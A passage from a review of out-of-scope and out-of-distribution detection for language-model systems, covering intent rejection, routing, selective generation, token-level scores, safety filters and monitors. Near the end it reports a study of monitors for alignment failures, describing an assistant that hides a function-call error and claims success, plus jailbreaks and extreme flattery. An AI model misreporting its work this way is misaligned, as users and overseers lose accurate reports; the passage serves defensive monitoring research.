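| Small classifier with a confidence threshold | 0.927 | 42.5% |
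| GPT-4o, intent names only | 0.772 | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 0.906 | 54.9% |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 0.930 | 62.7% |
| Hybrid, prompt with examples of similar intents | 0.933 | 70.7% |
| Hybrid, skeptical prompt | 0.897 | 84.0% |

Examples helped GPT-4o recognize the supported intents but made it accept more unsupported ones. On CLINC150, they improved both results.

The skeptical prompt, which instructed GPT-4o to lean toward rejection, raised recall by 21 percentage points compared with the balanced prompt and lowered F1 on supported intents by about 0.03. On the telecommunications data, recall rose by 10 points and F1 fell by 0.075. Rewording the prompt therefore trades F1 for recall, much as moving a threshold does.

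Narrowing the question helped weaker models most. On CLINC150, the hybrid with the balanced prompt raised OOD recall from 55% to 97% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 56% to 95% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o reached 97% with the same method. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from comparing a request with a long list in one step.

### Questions that a document cannot answer

Many companies use an LLM to answer questions from their own documents. A search system finds a relevant document, and the LLM should answer only if the document contains the answer. The document defines where the task ends, so the LLM has all the information it needs to tell whether a question is within the task.

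Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (*ELOQ*, 2025) built a test from 2,000 news articles from 2024. They had an LLM list the facts in each article, hid some of them, and asked it to guess the missing ones without seeing the article. They removed guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. For an article about the wide receiver Justin Jefferson's injury, one question was why the Minnesota Vikings drafted him despite his lack of speed, which the article never discusses. Human annotators found that about 95% of a sample of questions had the right label.

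In only 14% of cases, GPT-3.5 with a basic prompt pointed out that the article did not contain the answer. Adding two worked examples raised this to 62%. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 71% to 92% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Peng and colleagues credit the reasoning abilities of larger models, but this prompt also told the model to state explicitly when a question had no answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that instruction.

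They then compared two ways of detecting out-of-scope questions. One asks the LLM directly. The other adds an unused token to the end of the prompt and feeds the model's internal representation of that token to a small classifier. The classifier did better than direct questioning for all three models they trained it on. With representations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was about as accurate as asking a 70-billion-parameter one.

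This suggests that a model's representations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. But the comparison favored the classifier in two ways. The classifier was trained on thousands of labeled questions produced by the same procedure, while the prompted models were given none. With the direct prompt, the models were also asked whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities missing from the article, although a question can mention only names that appear in the article and still have no answer there.

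The classifier probably did more than recognize the style of the artificial questions, because a smaller sentence-embedding model trained for the same task did worse than every LLM in the comparison.

### Passing only the uncertain requests to an LLM

Operators can combine a small model with a large one through routing, where a small classifier handles the requests it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to an LLM. AESOP similarly divides work between fast and slow stages in robots.

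Arora and colleagues measured the classifier's confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network several times with random parts switched off. If the runs disagree about the intent, the request goes to the LLM. The average time per request is:

average time = t_small + r × t_LLM

Here t_small is the time the classifier takes, t_LLM is the time the LLM takes, and r is the share of requests passed on. Suppose the classifier takes 0.03 seconds per run and runs ten times, the LLM takes 2.345 seconds on average, and 30% of requests go to the LLM:

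0.30 + 0.30 × 2.345 ≈ 1.00 seconds

The first and last of these timings come from Arora and colleagues' tests with Claude 3 Haiku, and the 30% is an assumption that matches their measured average of 1.005 seconds. Their hybrid had a mean F1 of 0.696, between the improved SetFit (0.658) and Haiku alone (0.736). No user waits the average time in this example, since 70% wait 0.3 seconds and the other 30% wait 2.6. Running the ten passes in parallel could cut the average to about 0.73 seconds.

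Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, avoid the repeated runs. Their system, UDRIL, works as follows:

1. A small classifier, DistilBERT, ranks the supported intents.
2. An uncertainty score measures how poorly the request's embedding can be reconstructed from patterns in the training data.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of the top three intents and either picks one or rejects the request.

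Researchers fine-tuned an LLM without any real out-of-scope requests. For each training example, they made a second copy that listed three wrong intents and gave "out-of-scope" as the correct answer. This taught the model to reject a request when none of the listed intents fit.

The table gives F1 scores for the three public data sets that Arora and colleagues used and for 6,492 real requests to the dialogue system at Zaera and colleagues' company.

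| Requests sent to the LLM | Public data, fine-tuned LLM | Company data, fine-tuned LLM | Company data, ordinary LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| Moderate share | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| Many | 0.761 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Sending every request to the LLM was never the best choice. Without fine-tuning, the company's results got steadily worse as the LLM handled more requests, because its answers replaced those of a classifier trained on the company's own data. On the public data, a much smaller fine-tuned model with routing did slightly better than Claude 3 Haiku alone, which scored 0.745.

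When the LLM received all requests, fine-tuning also increased its rejection rate for out-of-scope company requests from 40% to 70%. However, about half of its rejections were wrong both before and after.

Routing has a built-in limit, because the LLM cannot reject a request it never receives:

out-of-scope recall = share of out-of-scope requests routed × share of those that the LLM rejects

In the setting that routed the fewest requests, UDRIL sent 70% of the out-of-scope requests about supplements to the LLM, so even a perfect LLM would have missed the other 30%. The setting that routed the most sent 96%. Like the softmax scores, UDRIL can still fail when the small classifier is confidently wrong.

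Another design rejects requests before classifying them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) uses an embedding model with only 22 million parameters as a gate. The gate divides the examples of each intent into two clusters, draws a boundary around each cluster, and rejects any request outside all of them. It had a higher F1 for out-of-scope requests than seven older methods, but the comparison did not include a prompted LLM. F1 fell for every method as the number of known intents grew. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because treating more intents as known leaves fewer out-of-scope requests in the test.

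### What a newer model costs and gains

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, given only a list of intents, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier on CLINC150 and on ATIS, a collection of requests about flights.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ATIS | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| In-scope accuracy on CLINC150 | 96.0% | 89.2% |
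| Out-of-scope recall on CLINC150 | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Median time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Charge per 1,000 requests | None | $0.25 |

A million requests would cost only $250, so delay may matter more than money. Half of the requests would take about a second or longer, and one in twenty would take at least 1.8 seconds. Rodrigues and Vas, who work on voice assistants, treat half a second as the limit for natural conversation.

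Claude had much higher recall than RoBERTa, but the published recall and F1 scores imply that it also rejected more in-scope requests, about 3.5% compared with 0.24%. Both models' rejections were mostly correct because about 18% of the test requests were out-of-scope. If only 1% had been out-of-scope, about 20% of Claude's rejections would be correct, compared with about 70% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa might also catch more out-of-scope requests if its threshold were set to reject more, so the difference in recall partly reflects how readily each model rejects requests.

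The LLM has a clearer advantage when the operator changes the boundary. Rodrigues and Vas divided the CLINC150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app, was 96.8% accurate on it and 0% accurate on the second, because it could only output the first app's labels. Claude was about 94% accurate on both when given the list of intents for each app. A company that launches a new app every week could not easily collect training data for each one.

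### Whether better prompts and newer models solve the problem

Newer models do much better. With only the intent names in the prompt, GPT-4o reached an OOD F1 of 0.716 on BANKING77, which Sali and Toraman compared with an earlier result of 0.338 for GPT-3.5. The data splits and prompts differed, but probably not enough to explain the whole gain. GPT-4o still did worse with longer lists of intents. Its OOD recall with examples in the prompt fell from 88% to 64% when the number of supported insurance intents rose from 17 to 51.

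By 2025, the best models could almost always tell when a question was plainly unrelated to their task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, listing what each should and should not do. They asked each assistant 50 relevant questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

| Model | Unrelated questions refused | Relevant questions accepted |
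|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku can surely tell a chemistry question from a banking question, so a habit of being helpful explains its 7.9% better than a failure to understand does. Many models also refused far less often when the researchers disguised unrelated questions as relevant ones.

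Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. It lowered the refusal rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 97% to 38%, but raised the 30-billion-parameter version's rate from 82% to almost 100%.

Reminders in the prompt also had mixed effects. After each question, Lei and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to focus on the original instructions. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 98% of unrelated questions and still accepted 98% of relevant ones. With the same reminder, Gemma 3 27B accepted 37% of relevant questions, down from 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57%, down from 97%.

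A test from October 2026 still found low rejection rates among open models. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gave LLMs the text of 2,909 scanned documents, a list of 16 categories that fit none of them, and the option to reject. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B rejected 37% to 64% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected 3% to 20%. A rate of 3% is poor, but a high rate would not prove good judgment, because the test did not measure how often the models would reject documents that did belong to a category.

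None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow a written boundary much more closely but would still depend on the operator to define it. Sali and Toraman suspect that BANKING77 is hard partly because some labels are misleading and some examples fit more than one intent. Suppose a bank supports "card arrival" but not "delivery estimate", and a customer asks when a new card will come. The request fits both descriptions, so even a more capable model would have to guess which one the bank meant, or ask.

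## What if the input is unfamiliar to the language model itself?

The third disagreement is whether an LLM removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs or only moves it to the LLM itself. Supporters of LLM-based methods argue that a model trained on so much text has covered nearly every subject, so few inputs will be new to it. Critics reply that an LLM's training data is also limited. A question about a drug approved last week may be in ordinary English even though the drug appears nowhere in that data, and the LLM can answer it as fluently as any other question.

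The likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues cannot show which inputs are unfamiliar to the base LLM itself, because it uses the base LLM as a model of all text.

### Why the older scores do not carry over

Most older scores assume a fixed list of classes, while an LLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Several tokens may continue a sentence equally well, so a low maximum probability may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways.

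An LLM also writes a sequence of tokens rather than giving one answer per input as a classifier does, so a detector has to combine the scores of many tokens. One early mistake can affect all the later tokens, because the model predicts each token from those before it.

Another problem is that distance scores need statistics from the training data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often keep this data secret, and that even public data is usually too large for the calculation. It is also unclear which data should count as in-distribution. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train LLMs in several phases, on data so broad that researchers struggle to find test inputs that are truly OOD.

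### Deciding when to show an answer

Researchers first studied OOD detection for generated text in smaller models whose training data they knew. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned the summarization model PEGASUS on BBC news articles. When they gave it CNN articles, it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

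The simplest score for a generated text is its perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own output tokens low probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)])

Here x is the input and y₁ to y_T are the output tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Like the maximum softmax probability, perplexity depends only on the model's output probabilities.

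Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They averaged the embeddings of all the input tokens, measured the distance from this average to the BBC articles, and subtracted its distance to general web text. They then did the same for the output tokens. The table gives the AUROC.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Distance, input | Distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
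| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity tended to rank CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than BBC articles, while the distances detected all four groups fairly well. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) also found that such low-compute scores often did better than large ensembles of models.

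But a model trained on BBC articles may still write a good summary of an article from another newspaper, so rejecting every OOD input would be wasteful. Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system shows an output only if it is likely to be good. One version adds two percentile ranks:

total = percentile rank of perplexity + percentile rank of OOD score

For example, a text at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for the OOD score has a total of 120. The system withholds the outputs with the highest totals.

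To test this, Ren and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The signs are reversed here so that a higher value means a better prediction of quality.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
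|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| OOD score of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The OOD score was almost useless for telling which BBC summaries were good. It helped when the collections were mixed, probably because it identified the kinds of text that the model summarized badly. Even the combined score agreed only moderately with human judgment.

### What averaging hides

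Ren and colleagues represented each text by the average of its token embeddings. Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. In their example, each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have averages close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

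AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens pointing in a learned direction w:

pooled(Z, w) = a₁z₁ + … + a_S z_S

a_s = e^(β w·z_s) / (e^(β w·z₁) + … + e^(β w·z_S))

Here Z is the set of token embeddings z₁ to z_S, and β controls how unequal the weights are. With β = 0, this is the ordinary average.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, w·z is 2 for one token of the ID text and −2 for the other, so their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the pooled value along w is about 1.93. For the OOD text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the pooled value is 0.

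The full method learns many directions and compares each text with the pooled tokens of the whole training set:

distance = sum over j of [w_j·pooled(Z, w_j) − w_j·pooled(training tokens, w_j)]²

In the example, the training set also has a pooled value of about 1.93, so the distance is about 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text. Training adjusts the directions to keep the distance small for ID texts, and a second loss term prevents the trivial solution of shrinking every direction to zero. With β = 0 and as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, the distance can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance, so AP-OOD generalizes the older score.

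On the BBC summarization task, AP-OOD used the input embeddings to reduce the average FPR95 to 4.7%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the hardest set, it reduced FPR95 from 74.2% to 12.9%.

The gain was much smaller for translation from English to French, where the average FPR95 fell from 77.1% to 70.4%. Perplexity was the best earlier score for this task. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it works better for translation than for summarization because a source sentence allows few correct translations, while an article has many good summaries.

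That explanation may not be enough. For texts about computing, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 in their study but 0.34 in the study by Ren and colleagues. Both teams used the same type of translation model and the same training collection, but different training procedures. The direction of the score may therefore reverse even between similar models.

AP-OOD learned from 100,000 embedded training texts in these tests. The developer of a small translation model can supply such texts, but a company that rents an LLM can't do so for the LLM's pre-training data. Hofmann and colleagues tested a small, 160-million-parameter model of the same general type as an LLM and left larger ones to future work.

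### Treating each token as a class

Liu and colleagues avoid needing training data by using the LLM's last layer. At each step, this layer works like a classifier whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. It computes a logit for each token c by multiplying the current embedding z by a weight vector w_c and adding a constant b_c.

They adapted two scores from image classifiers. The first, fDBD, measures how far the embedding is from the point where another token would overtake the leading one:

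D(c) = |(w_top − w_c)·z + (b_top − b_c)| / ‖w_top − w_c‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is how far apart the two weight vectors are, because a smaller change in the embedding can close the gap when the vectors are farther apart. If the logits are 12 and 9 and the weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the distance is 3 / 1.5 = 2.

The detector averages this distance over the k most likely alternatives and divides by the embedding's distance from μ, the average training embedding. It then averages the result over all T tokens of the answer:

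fDBD score = average over t of [average over c of D_t(c) / ‖z_t − μ‖]

A low score means that the model was often close to choosing a different token, which suggests a wrong answer.

Nobody outside the developer can calculate μ, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, which they can compute from the last layer alone. In Llama 3.2 3B, the constants b_c are all zero, so this point is the origin.

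The other score, NCI, measures how closely the embedding points toward the leading token's weight vector:

NCI score = w_top·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

When μ and the constants are zero, this equals the maximum logit divided by the length of the embedding, so it is closely related to the maximum-logit score for image classifiers.

The tests used questions about common sense (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers and checks them for contradictions, and P(True) prompts the model to judge its own answer.

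| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
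| Qwen 2.5 7B, P(True) | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The fDBD score did best or tied for best in every column, and it added only about 2% to the time per token. It also beat perplexity on all three tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But with an AUROC of 0.76, it still puts about a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. The method also requires a model's embeddings and last layer, which companies that sell access to closed models usually do not provide.

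### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues call any incorrect answer a hallucination, and their tests didn't require the questions to be unfamiliar. They use formulas from OOD detection to detect failures, which is the aim Jaeger and colleagues recommend. A good result therefore doesn't show that the scores can detect unfamiliar questions.

Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs often occur together, as with the CNN articles and the summary about copyright, but either can occur alone. For example, LLMs still get some school mathematics problems wrong, even though these problems are among the most common kinds of text in AI research.

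The translation tests by Ren and colleagues include the opposite case, legal texts that came from a different source than the training data but that the model translated well. The relative Mahalanobis distance ranked these texts as more familiar than the ID sentences, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.39. On an OOD benchmark, this is a failure, although keeping the translations was the right choice for selective generation. The legal texts also shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set, so it is debatable whether they were unfamiliar.

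The distinction affects what an operator should do next. If the LLM gets a routine calculation wrong, it may need a calculator or a second attempt. The operator may need to add new documents when many users start asking about a new product, even if the LLM happened to answer the first few questions correctly.

### Flagging whatever is not typical

An operator who does not know what an LLM was trained on can still collect examples of acceptable use. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a safety filter this way. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, so they can miss new kinds of attack. This one learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags whatever differs from them:

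1. Three embedding models turn each prompt into three embeddings.
2. For each embedding, the detector makes four measurements of how the prompt's neighborhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. One of them is whether the prompt is as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's own nearest neighbors are.
3. A simple model learns which combinations of the twelve measurements are normal for safe prompts.
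4. The detector flags a new prompt if its combination is unusual.

As with OT-DETECTOR, a prompt's score depends partly on the rest of the batch, because two of the four measurements use the other prompts in it.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the detector on six collections of toxic text and hate speech. The better of its two versions flagged between 2% and 19% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of harmful ones. The two best competing filters flagged between 11% and 54%. If 1% of prompts were harmful, about a third of alarms would be correct for a detector that flagged 2% of safe prompts, but only about 5% for one that flagged 19%.

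The test may overstate how well the detector works. The safe examples were instructions to an AI assistant, while several of the harmful collections consisted of social media posts, so the detector could partly rely on the difference in style. Its good results in more than a dozen languages may be overstated too, because its safe examples were in English. The test doesn't show whether the detector would also flag a harmless question in Japanese.

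Results on harmful requests to assistants were much more mixed. The same version flagged 17% of safe prompts on one collection and 88% on two others. It flagged only about 4% of safe prompts on a collection whose harmful requests were disguised as study questions, so style cannot explain all of its success. On harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, it raised more false alarms than Llama Guard 3, a conventional safety filter.

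The approach fails when safe and harmful texts are nearly the same. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other, sometimes because of a single word. Neither their detector nor any other they tested did much better than guessing.

### Reading the response as well

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own. A request for ways to kill a "child" may be violent, or it may refer to a child process, a program started by another program. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore examines the LLM's response together with the prompt.

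The user first describes a category to detect, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that do not, and then answers them all. The detector joins the embeddings of each prompt and its response into one vector Z, and fits one Gaussian to each group. Its score is a likelihood ratio:

score = log [p_match(Z) / p_other(Z)]

The detector can recompute this score after each new token and stop the response early. In the tests, it waited for at most 20 tokens and accepted the prompt if the score was still inconclusive.

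PROOD had an AUROC of 0.99 for questions that needed unavailable tools, such as a request for the current weather, and 0.98 for harmful requests hidden among junk text. Tint reports false-alarm rates of about 2% on both. It also did slightly better than GPT-4 at sorting toxic prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

Some of the comparison figures cannot be right, so the size of PROOD's lead is uncertain. For the harmful requests, an older method has a reported AUROC of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 7.8% when it catches 95% of the target prompts. Those two rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88.

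PROOD also needs someone to name the category in advance, as do the methods that generate outlier labels for images. The category depends more on the system than on the LLM, since an assistant with access to a weather service can answer weather questions.

The response may help partly because it contains a refusal. If Llama 3 replies that it cannot provide live data, the detector can easily flag the input. An operator might then be able to rely on the refusal and leave out the detector.

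### Can a model's own refusal replace a detector?

Relying on refusals works only if the model declines when it does not know the answer. Suppose two models each fail to answer 100 factual questions correctly. The first guesses wrong on 60 and declines the rest, while the second guesses wrong on only five.

These rates measure guessing rather than OOD detection, because a question about the score of a forgotten football match is an ordinary kind of question even if the model never learned the answer. A model can also get a low rate by declining too readily, since declining a question it could have answered counts in its favor. Still, a company that relied on refusals would get very different protection from these two models, and would have to retest them after every update.

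A refusal comes from the same network as the answer, so whatever makes an unfamiliar question look routine can affect both. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B performed close to or below chance when prompted to judge its own answers, although scores computed from its last layer were informative. Qwen 2.5 7B judged its answers better, and the newest models may do better still. But a plain refusal is a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust.

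Refusal does not help when the model's own behavior is the problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that calls a software function, gets an error and tells the user that the task succeeded. An assistant that hides an error like this will not stop to report that the situation is unusual.

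Feng and colleagues tested whether separate monitors could catch such failures. Because nobody can be sure what data existing safety filters were trained on, they trained their own filter on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and deception about function calls. In the training data, function calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so a filter could learn to treat every function call as safe. An OOD detector could flag the error message from a failed call because nothing like it appeared in training.

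Combining a filter with two OOD detectors, based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. Adding OOD detection helped more than using a filter with 20 times as many parameters.

The combination can also raise more false alarms, because an unusual conversation is not necessarily unsafe. To measure this, Feng and colleagues included harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest that developers add harmless cases to the training data as they find them, so that the detector stops flagging them. The combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures on average.
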